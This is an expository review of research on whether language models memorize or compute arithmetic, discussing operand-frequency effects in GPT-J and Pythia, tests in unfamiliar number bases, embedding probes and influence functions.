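# Operand frequency and unfamiliar number bases as tests of memorized arithmetic in language models

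## Memorized and computed arithmetic, and how a test could tell them apart

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict what text comes next. It can also answer questions, including questions in arithmetic. Suppose a user asks for 24 × 18 and the model correctly replies 432. It might have recalled the product from its training text, or it might have computed it using internal steps that would also work for a pair of numbers that appeared in no document.

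Researchers have tried to distinguish memorized from computed arithmetic using only a model's answers, by changing the question and measuring how accuracy changes. Two such experiments are often cited in arguments about memorization. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models were more accurate on numbers that were common in their training text. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found that accuracy on addition was near-perfect in base ten but fell sharply in bases such as 9. Whether either result is a sign of recall depends on what the alternatives to recall would predict.

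### From question to answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a run of digits. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Both models therefore receive 24 as one token, without separate tokens for 2 and 4. To use the digits, a model must have learned during training which digits the token stands for.

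Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the text it uses is called the pretraining corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller collections of instructions and worked solutions. The weights then stay fixed, but the prompt still affects the output a good deal. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so the model can write down a carried 1 instead of keeping track of it internally.

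Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one position to another. In "226 − 68 =", for instance, a head can copy information about 68 to the position of the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the result. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next token. When the answer is one token long and the model writes no steps, the model recalls or calculates the answer in a single pass through the layers.

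### Number bases and carrying

In positional notation with base *b*, the digits run from 0 to *b* − 1, and each place is worth *b* times the place to its right. So 27 means 2 × 10 + 7 in base 10, but 2 × 8 + 7, or twenty-three, in base 8. Bases above 10 need extra symbols, conventionally letters, such as A for ten in base 11 and base 16.

The schoolbook method of addition goes column by column from the right. In each column, add the two digits and any carry that came in, and call the total *s*. If *s* is less than *b*, write *s* and carry nothing. If *s* is *b* or more, write *s* − *b* and carry 1. Here is 27 + 35 in both bases:

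| Column | Base ten | Base 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 7 + 5 = twelve; write 2 (twelve minus ten), carry 1 | 7 + 5 = twelve; write 4 (twelve minus eight), carry 1 |
| Left | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6; write 6 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6; write 6 |
| Answer | 62 | 64 |

The base affects only one part of this procedure, the number at which a column carries over. Someone who knows the procedure can add in another base by changing that number, though people who have always added in base ten will be slow at it.

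A sum has the same digits in base 8 and base ten when no column adds up to more than 7. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both. About 24% of all sums of two two-digit numbers in base 8 are of this kind, so a model that could add only in base ten could still score 24% in base 8.

### Why recall is possible

A table of the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers is tiny by the standards of a language model. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, which make 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of operands (an operand is a number that an operation acts on, such as 24 and 18 in 24 × 18). The sums run from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible answers, or about 7.5 bits of information per entry and roughly 61,000 bits for the table. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and estimated that GPT-type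 models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the table would take roughly 17,000 parameters. A similar experiment with small transformers, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, at which the table would take roughly 77,000. GPT-J, the largest model that Razeghi and colleagues tested, has six billion parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers would take around 320 million parameters, which GPT-J has enough parameters for in principle. Storing the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers would take between four and five trillion, far more than GPT-J has.

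To recall an answer, a model needs the capacity to store it and must have encountered it in training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that with few-shot prompts the model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. They searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that matches became much rarer as sums got longer. A search of about 2.6 million post-training records for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1), and none of 98 six-digit sums. The search did not cover the pretraining corpus,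 so more of the sums may have appeared in training.

Two-digit addition is therefore close to the worst case for ruling out recall. But a model that could store a table of answers does not necessarily learn to do so in training. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer of only 701,000 parameters on 12,288 additions of seven-digit binary numbers. It learned them in fewer than 50 passes through the data and did almost as well on 4,096 held-out pairs. They then kept the same questions but replaced the answers with random ones, which the model could only memorize. After 1,000 passes, it had learned 87.8% of them. For this network, computing was far easier to learn than memorizing. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, because the small model was trained on three quarters of all possible problems and nothing else.

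### Three hypotheses

A model can compute answers with a method that works only in a narrow range of cases, so the division between memorized and computed arithmetic is too coarse. For example, Maltoni and Ferrara's small network added pairs of numbers it had never seen, which it could not have done by recall. But its vocabulary had no digits other than 0 and 1, and its training gave no indication that the base could change. It helps to separate three hypotheses about a model that adds well in base ten.

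The *stored answers* hypothesis is that the model retrieves the results of particular problems from its training. The *base-ten mechanism* hypothesis is that it computes sums, including unseen ones, through internal steps that work only in base ten. The *base-general procedure* hypothesis is that it applies one addition procedure in which the base is an adjustable setting, like the number at which a column carries in the schoolbook method.

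| Hypothesis | Rare operands (in base ten) | Unfamiliar bases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answers | Lower accuracy, since the corpus contains fewer solved problems with them | Failure, except on sums without a carry and on any solved sums in that base that the corpus contains |
| Base-ten mechanism | Little or no loss, if the model represents rare numbers as well as common ones | Failure, except on sums without a carry |
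| Base-general procedure | Little or no loss, if the model represents rare numbers as well as common ones | About the same accuracy as in base ten, if the model takes in which base the prompt asks for |

As the right-hand column shows, failure in base 9 is expected whether a model stores answers or uses a mechanism that works only in base ten. Wu and colleagues take a drop in unfamiliar bases to indicate procedures specific to the usual conditions, which need not be lists of remembered answers. Failure can therefore be evidence against a procedure that works in any base, but it cannot show that the model memorized its base-ten sums. Success would not be quite conclusive either, since a model with only a base-ten mechanism could convert the operands to base ten, add them and convert the result back.

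The frequency test seems better able to separate stored answers from the other two. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 24 times something as on 23 times something, whichever number is more common in the corpus. The test's weak point is the proviso in the table. A model that computes still has to start from its internal vector for the number, and if training has shaped that vector less well for a rare number, the calculation will go wrong more often even if the model has stored no answers. Common numbers also tend to be easier to work with. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are common in text and easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and acknowledged that confounders might remain. They also thought that the absence of a frequency effect would probably not show that a model reasons.

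More direct evidence against stored answers comes from problems that the model is unlikely to have seen. GPT-3 answered 80.2% of three-digit sums correctly, though under 1% of the problems were found in its training data, which is hard to explain by recall of whole problems. Razeghi and colleagues fairly objected that a search for exact phrases misses simpler statistical influences from the corpus, but such an influence is not a stored answer. Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. Bie and colleagues have since examined such errors systematically, in models from 2024 and 2025 and on numbers of up to 100 digits. In 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, the model had either shifted one operand sideways or mishandled a carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. One would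 expect such errors from a faulty procedure, not from a faulty table of answers. Because every sum was in base ten, the errors don't show whether the procedure works in other bases.

A real model may also fit more than one row of the table, for example by recalling 25 + 25 but computing 3,718 + 4,596. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. Nikankin and colleagues, who examined the internals of several models, reported "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The hypotheses are therefore best taken as claims about a given model on a given range of problems.

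### What a correct answer is evidence for

Evaluators ask a language model for 24 × 18 to learn how it would do on problems that are not on the test. A correct answer is evidence of arithmetic ability only if the model reached it in a way that carries over to those problems. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it supposedly measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and argued that for many abilities the process behind an answer matters as much as its correctness. One of their examples is that exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so a good score on them does not predict performance on larger numbers. Bie and colleagues found that performance declined on larger numbers in every model they tested without a tool for running code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did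 far better with such a tool because it usually used a short Python script to do the addition, so its score mostly measured whether it used the script and copied the result correctly.

The missing evidence is what psychologists call response process evidence, which Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines as evidence that the mechanism behind an output matches the one assumed when interpreting the score. More questions of the same kind do not provide it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. Similarly, the base-ten mechanism and the base-general procedure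 give the same answer to every base-ten sum, so no number of correct base-ten answers can show which one a model uses. A test in base 8 can distinguish them, but success in base 8 would not show that the model can add in base 11.

Some researchers therefore intervene on the network. Patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, gave a model "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one component with what it had produced for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much more likely the model became to answer 38 rather than 158. Ablation disables or replaces part of a model to see what the model can no longer do. If ablating a few neurons made the model fail at 24 + 18 but still solve 24 + 17 and 25 + 18, that would suggest a stored answer. If it disrupted carrying in both base 10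 and base 8, that would be evidence that the two bases share a mechanism.

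## Operand frequency and accuracy in GPT-J

OpenAI did not release the text it trained GPT-3 on, so outsiders could not check how often the numbers in its arithmetic tests appeared in that text. By early 2022, the open research group EleutherAI had made this check possible for several GPT-style models by publishing them with their training corpus, the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English documents from 22 sources. Razeghi and colleagues used these models and the Pile to test whether a model does better at arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in its corpus.

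### The design and the performance gap

The researchers tested GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and two smaller models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B. They counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appeared in the Pile, and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. They generated questions such as "What is 23 times 18?". The first operand was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. Each prompt began with 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. The choice of examples can affect the answers, so they averaged accuracy over five random draws of examples.

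The researchers paired every first operand with the same 50 second operands, so if GPT-J did better on 24 than on 23, the second operands could not be the reason. All the numbers were among the 200 most common in the corpus, and even the "rare" ones appeared millions of times. The researchers chose common numbers because they expected the models to represent them reliably.

To summarize the results they defined the performance gap, written Δ:

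Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With 100 first operands, each tenth contains ten numbers and therefore 500 problems. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 430 of the 500 problems with the ten most common numbers and 60 of the 500 with the ten rarest. Its accuracies are 86% and 12%, a gap of 74 percentage points.

A "term" here can also be a pair of numbers. For 23 × 18 = 414, the researchers ranked the problem separately by how often 23 appeared, how often 23 and 18 appeared close together, and how often 23 and 414 did. Each ranking has its own accuracy gap between frequent and rare terms.

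### Multiplication and addition

These are GPT-J's results with no examples, with two and with sixteen (accuracy in percent, gaps in percentage points):

| Operation | Examples | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
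| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

With two examples, GPT-J solved 35.9% of the multiplication problems overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on problems with the most common first operands than on those with the rarest. It therefore solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second, so the overall average describes neither group well. The addition gap was smaller, at 16.8 points, but it implies an error rate of at least 16.8% on the rarest numbers, compared with 11.8% overall.

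The paper's main illustration compares the neighboring numbers 23 and 24. The number 24 is more common in the Pile, and GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher on products with 24 than with 23.

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, the version published in December 2022, repeats the arithmetic tests with both operands between 0 and 99. With two examples, multiplication accuracy was 25.5%, and the gaps were 69.2 points by the frequency of a single operand and 87.0 by the frequency of an operand and the answer together. Addition accuracy was 80.6%, with gaps of 29.2 and 44.5 points. The effect remained, but the addition gaps were nearly twice as large as before, or larger, so the size of a gap depends a good deal on which problems are tested.

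### Hidden operations and units of time

In a harder variant, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" and "times" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the solved examples. With 16 examples, it got 26.2% of the additions and 11.0% of the multiplications right. The accuracy gap by frequency of the first operand was 38.5 points for addition and 39.6 for multiplication. They suspected that the model could not work out the operation and was matching patterns from its training text.

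They also asked GPT-J to convert units of time, as in "What is 24 hours in minutes?". For these questions, they counted how often the number appeared near the unit. They expected the conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication, since each conversion always uses the same multiplier (60 for hours to minutes). Given 16 examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds with 58.4% accuracy and a gap of 82.7 points, and years to months with 56.7% accuracy and a gap of 58.7 points.

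Converting decades to years was the exception. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with two examples to 96.7% with four, while the gap shrank from 38.8 points to 2.9. With eight or more examples, the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues thought the task was simple enough for GPT-J to generalize, since it only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number. They also acknowledged that they might have been counting the wrong thing.

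I would not lean too heavily on any one of the conversion gaps.

Each number yields only one question per conversion, so a tenth of the numbers gives about ten questions. When converting weeks to days, the gap dropped from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, while accuracy stayed at about 28%.

### Ceilings and floors

Overall accuracy limits how large a gap can be. If accuracy is *A* percent and *A* is above 90, the largest possible gap is 10 × (100 − *A*) points, which occurs when every error falls in the least frequent tenth. If *A* is below 10, the largest possible gap is 10 × *A* points, which occurs when every correct answer falls in the most frequent tenth.

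When GPT-J converted decades to years with eight examples, its accuracy was 99.6%, so the accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands could not have exceeded 4 points. The observed gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that frequency had stopped mattering. The result with four examples is more informative because accuracy was 96.7%, which allowed a gap of up to 33 points, and the observed gap was 2.9 points.

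Razeghi and colleagues reported that the gap tended to grow with the number of solved examples, and took this as a further sign that patterns in the pretraining data were guiding the model. But most of the growth in plain arithmetic came between zero and two examples, when GPT-J went from failing nearly everything to solving a fair share. With no examples, its accuracy on addition was 1.6%, too low for a gap above 16 points. Beyond two examples, the multiplication gap by first operand fell slightly, from 77.6 to 73.3 points. The addition gap by operand and answer grew from 21.9 to 31.0 points, but in the published rerun it shrank from 44.5 to 22.4.

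The two smaller GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J, and frequency affected their accuracy much less. Their few correct answers were still mostly on common numbers. A model that can barely multiply has little accuracy to lose on rare numbers, so a small gap between common and rare numbers does not suggest that it relies less on its training data.

### The dispute over GPT-3's overlap check

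Razeghi and colleagues directed part of their argument at the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. That paper reported finding very few of its three-digit addition problems in the training data, and only 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. For its other benchmarks, it compared scores with and without test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Both checks look for text that matches the test item. Razeghi and colleagues objected that accuracy varied with the frequency of a single number, which neither check would detect. They recommended showing that a model's accuracy is robust to such frequencies before claiming that it can reason.

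They were right that the search was narrow. Looking for "48 + 76 =" and "48 plus 76" misses a table of sums laid out in rows, or a sentence that gives the total of 48 and 76. A count of numbers within five words of each other would catch many of these, but also 48 and 76 in a list of page numbers. The count of 48 alone is almost no evidence of whether the corpus contains the answer to 48 + 76. The gap shows that accuracy correlates with frequency in GPT-J, but not that GPT-3 had seen more of its test problems than the search found.

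In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues tested recall more directly by removing the problems that GPT-J solved more than 85% of the time, which they considered the most likely to be memorized. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on operand frequency, and they concluded that the effect went beyond memorization of whole problems. The criterion is crude because it also removes any problem that GPT-J could reliably compute. But the result makes it hard to treat the accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands as a simple measure of stored answers. Wu and colleagues, who cited the first version in 2023, interpreted the frequency effect as a sign of "overfitting and memorization effects", which is a stronger reading than the published test supports.

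### Common numbers are easier

Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with. A toy example shows that this alone can produce a performance gap between common and rare numbers.

Imagine a solver that has no stored answers and has never seen a corpus. It multiplies by the schoolbook method, one digit at a time, and works out each single-digit product by repeated addition. It never makes a mistake when one of the digits is 0 or 1, or when it adds up the partial results. Every other single-digit product goes wrong 40% of the time. For 7 × 34 it needs two such products, so it succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. For 67 × 34 it needs four, and succeeds 13% of the time. Averaged over second operands from 1 to 50, as in the original experiment, its accuracy is:

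| First operand | Toy solver's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or 10 | 100% |
| 2 to 9 | 50.9% |
| Two digits, neither of them 0 or 1, such as 67 | 28.8% |

Suppose the ten most common numbers in some corpus are 1 to 10 and the ten rarest are all like 67. The solver's accuracy would be 60.7% on the common numbers and 28.8% on the rare ones, a gap of about 32 points. Its accuracy over all first operands from 0 to 99 is 38.7%, close to GPT-J's 35.9%.

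GPT-J's gap was more than twice as large, at 77.6 points. But the gap in the toy example depends on how steeply accuracy falls as problems get harder. A solver that always succeeds on problems with one error-prone product and always fails on those with two or more would have a gap of 56 points. Difficulty could therefore account for a large part of GPT-J's gap, though these examples don't show how much. Difficulty also confounds the gap by operand and answer, probably more severely. Products in the original test ran from 0 to 4,950, and small answers tend to be both common in text and easy to compute.

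Razeghi and colleagues wrote that a gap of zero is probably not sufficient for reasoning but may be necessary. If reasoning includes calculation that sometimes goes wrong, a zero gap is not necessary, because the toy solver calculates every answer and still has a gap. The researchers made no causal claim and called for experiments that intervene on training.

An earlier anecdote about GPT-3 has the same problem. *Exploring Generalization Ability* reports the case in full: 

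GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321, but gave the same answer to 12345678 + 8765432, which equals 21111110. The 2021 paper that reports these answers conjectures that GPT-3 could not calculate and had memorized the first sum from the internet. That sum is surely more common, but it also has no carries, while the second has seven. The repeated answer looks like recall, but a faulty procedure could produce nearly the same number, since shifting the shorter operand one column to the left gives 99999998.

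Carrying makes addition harder for people too. In *Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019), people took about 60% longer on additions with four carries than on additions with none, and small neural networks also needed more steps to reach an answer. But difficulty may come partly from frequency. People are slower at multiplying larger digits, and *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) reproduced this pattern in a simulated learner that had practiced small numbers more often. If something similar holds for language models, controlling for difficulty could remove part of a real frequency effect.

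The comparison of 23 with 24 is less vulnerable to this confound than the overall gap. The two numbers are almost the same size, and the toy solver does equally well on both. Multiplying by 4 produces a carry for more digits than multiplying by 3, so 24 should be slightly harder by the schoolbook method. Yet GPT-J did over 20 points better on it. But 24 has many factors, which helps anyone who uses shortcuts (24 × 25 is 6 × 100), while 23 is prime. One pair chosen as an illustration is also weak evidence. Many pairs matched for size, carries and factors would be far more convincing.

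### Replication in the Pythia models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the arithmetic test on a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had all seen the same data in the same order, and the researchers had saved copies, or checkpoints, throughout training. They used the versions trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. For each checkpoint they counted only the text that the model had seen up to that point. The multiplication gaps by first operand, with four solved examples, were:

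| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The frequency effect therefore also occurs in models other than GPT-J. Biderman and colleagues described it as emerging in larger models, with an abrupt change after step 65,000. But the multiplication gaps grew more gradually, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model already had a gap of 33.6 points at step 39,000. A floor effect probably explains much of the difference between model sizes, since models below a billion parameters did poorly on arithmetic even late in training, which left little room for a gap.

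The models shared their data and most of their design, so differences in these could not explain the results. However, the study did not control for operand difficulty. A model that learns easy problems first would also show a widening gap during training, even if frequency had no effect.

Later work has the same difficulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined tests in which researchers change the numbers in school word problems. It controls for large numbers by adding up the base-ten logarithms of all the numbers in a question. The paper acknowledges that this measure reflects both how many digits the numbers have and how rare they are in training data. This control helps isolate other effects, but it cannot separate frequency from difficulty.

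Biderman and colleagues' study of gender bias suggests a way to separate the effect of an operand's frequency from that of its difficulty. They resumed training from late checkpoints on the same text, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. A similar experiment could make 23 more common than 24 in the remaining text. Multiplying by 23 would be no easier than before, so if accuracy on 23 rose relative to 24, frequency would be the likely cause.

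### Whether a pretrained model is trying to answer

GPT-J was not post-trained to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not draw conclusions about reasoning from such models, and they list the 2022 frequency study among those that tested only models of this kind. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a model that continues a question this way is doing what it was trained to do. A wrong answer from GPT-J might therefore mean that it did not attempt the multiplication, rather than that it could not multiply.

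They support the argument with an experiment on 13 pretrained models. They gave the models 7,600 valid arguments to complete ("If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,") and 7,600 invalid ones with the second premise changed to "Sam made dinner". Most of the models usually completed both kinds with the other clause of the first premise, which follows logically only in the valid arguments.

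The objection clearly applies to the results without examples. GPT-J scored 1.6% on addition with no examples and 88.2% with two, and two examples can hardly have taught it to add. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model is similarly sensitive to the prompt. At the end of training, its multiplication gap was 4.0 points with no examples and 66.0 with four, although the numbers and corpus were the same.

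The possibility that GPT-J was not attempting the arithmetic is less damaging to the results with solved examples. Chan and colleagues accept that such examples could in theory control for this problem, but warn that a model may copy only superficial features such as the format. In the published version, GPT-J answered 23 × 18 with 462 instead of 414, which could be a failed calculation or just a number that looks right. Still, the model's high accuracy on addition suggests that two examples were usually enough to make it attempt the sum. If it failed to attempt half the problems regardless of operand, accuracy would halve in both the most and least frequent tenths of operands, and so would the gap between them. Failure to attempt the task could create a gap only if it happened more often with rare numbers.

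Chan and colleagues also warned that findings about pretrained models may not carry over to post-trained ones. This is harder to check with the original test, because the post-trained Olmo 3 models in Dalton's study got between 97.7% and 99.6% of two-digit sums right. At those accuracies, the largest possible accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands is between 4 and 23 points, so a frequency test on current models would need longer numbers or harder operations.

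## How training data could produce the frequency effect

Difficulty may explain much of GPT-J's accuracy gap between common and rare operands. If frequency explains the rest, it could have affected what the model learned in at least three ways. A corpus that mentions 24 more often than 23 probably contains more solved problems with 24, so the model may have stored more of their answers. The extra mentions also give training more chances to adjust the model's internal vector for 24, which may make that vector more precise. The corpus probably also contains more worked calculations with 24, from which the model may have learned how to multiply by it.

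Worked calculations can produce a frequency effect only if what the model learns from them is specific to the numbers they contain. Someone who learns long multiplication from examples with 24 can also use it on 23, but a shortcut such as doubling 12 times the other number works only for 24.

The three routes make different predictions about an experiment that resumes GPT-J's training on text with extra 23s in it. It matters what kind of text the extra 23s appear in:

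| Route | Effect of 23 in prices, dates and page numbers | Effect of worked products of 23 with numbers other than 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answers | No change on 23 × 18 | No change on 23 × 18 |
| More precise representation | Better on 23 × 18 and on 23 + 18 | Better on 23 × 18 and on 23 + 18 |
| Worked procedures | No change on 23 × 18 | Better on 23 × 18, little change on 23 + 18 |

The existing studies each test a piece of this.

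### How precisely models represent numbers

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector it looks up before the first layer. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely embeddings represent numbers in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The study used a probe, a small decoder trained to recover a number from its embedding.

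Earlier probes had assumed that embeddings encode a number's size along a straight line, and they recovered the numbers poorly. The new probe assumes Fourier features, which represent a number as a position on a circle that repeats with a fixed period. On a circle with period 10, 23 and 43 share a position, but a circle with period 100 tells them apart. For each whole number *n*, the probe starts with a fixed list *s*ₙ of sines and cosines and compares it with the embedding *x*:

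score(*n*) = (*W*ₒᵤₜ *s*ₙ) · (*W*ᵢₙ *x*)

Training adjusts the two matrices *W*, which map the list and the embedding into the same 100-dimensional space. The probe then picks the number with the highest score. A model has only one embedding for each number, so the researchers held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time and tested the probe on them. As a check, they also ran the probe on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, and its accuracy was zero on both.

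The probe was nearly perfect on real embeddings for every model except OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely follow the circular pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must represent numbers well in some other format. When the probe misreads a number, the embedding may therefore be unusual but still precise.

Kadlčík and colleagues next checked how many of each model's arithmetic errors involved an operand that the probe had misread (all figures in percent):

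| Model | Additions wrong | Share of these with a misread operand | Subtractions wrong | Share of these with a misread operand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 39.12 | 28.08 | 9.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 21.34 | 0.36 | 29.51 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 41.22 | 0.17 | 26.83 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 4.61 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 8.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

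These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the problems had a misread operand. If the probe misread one number in ten, about 19% of all problems would contain a misread operand, so a 19% share among the errors would not be evidence that misreadings and errors are related.

The comparison can be worked out for Llama 3 1B, for which the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition operands ran from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one of these that could occur. It appeared in 0.4% of the pairs but 4.61% of the errors, a share more than eleven times as high, which implies that the model failed on roughly 30% of sums with 4. In the subtractions, 4, 977 and 999 could all occur. About 0.6% of the pairs contained at least one of them, and these pairs made up 0.39% of the errors, slightly less than chance. So for this model, the whole association between misread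 numbers and errors comes from additions involving 4. Single-digit operands might be difficult for some other reason, so it would help to know how the model did on 3 and 5, which the probe read correctly.

Correcting the embeddings is a better test because it changes the suspected cause. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four misread embeddings of Llama 3 1B until the probe could read them, without changing the rest of the model. On additions with one of the four numbers as an operand or answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, so about three quarters of the errors remained. On multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is causal evidence that imprecise embeddings produce some errors, although they call the scale of the experiment anecdotal.

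Kadlčík and colleagues did not count numbers in a corpus, so their results don't show that rare numbers have worse embeddings. The four misread numbers give little reason to expect it, since 977 may well be rare but 0 and 4 are surely among the most common numbers in any text. The corpus behind OLMo 2 is public, so someone could fairly easily compare the probe's errors with how often each number appears in it.

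*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the circular pattern in later layers too, and in ordinary sentences as well as bare arithmetic. On problems that a model had got wrong, the researchers pushed its internal activations toward the pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. These figures are much higher than the earlier ones, but because the intervention used the correct answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use a number in this format, not that imprecise operands had caused the errors.

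The evidence that frequency is related to internal representations is better for facts than for arithmetic. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J and two OLMo models on relations such as country to capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear formula, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*, that maps the model's vector *s* for the subject (France) to the vector *o* from which the model produces the object (Paris). They tested each formula by using it to edit the subject's vector and recording how often the model switched to the intended object.

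The edits' success rate correlated strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text (*r* = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject appeared overall (*r* = 0.66). In GPT-J, the edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose subject and object appeared together at least about 2,000 times. For OLMo-7B, the threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences, whether they came early or late in training.

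This result may not carry over to arithmetic, although GPT-J's gap was also larger when frequency was counted for the operand and answer together than for the operand alone. The result is correlational, and it concerns facts, which a model has to store. A linear formula for capitals describes how the model retrieves a stored answer, so it can't be used to separate representation from storage. The thresholds are also hard to transfer because they apply to pairs (in arithmetic, something like 23 and 414), not single operands.

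### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model recalls an answer, the answer should depend on documents that contain it. The direct way to check is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents and a model with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate the outcome with influence functions:

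influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *L* is the model's prediction error on the document. The two gradients (∇) describe which changes to the weights would make the answer more likely and which would make the document harder to predict. If the changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer more likely, the influence is positive. The matrix *H* corrects for how much each change would increase the prediction error on the rest of the training data.

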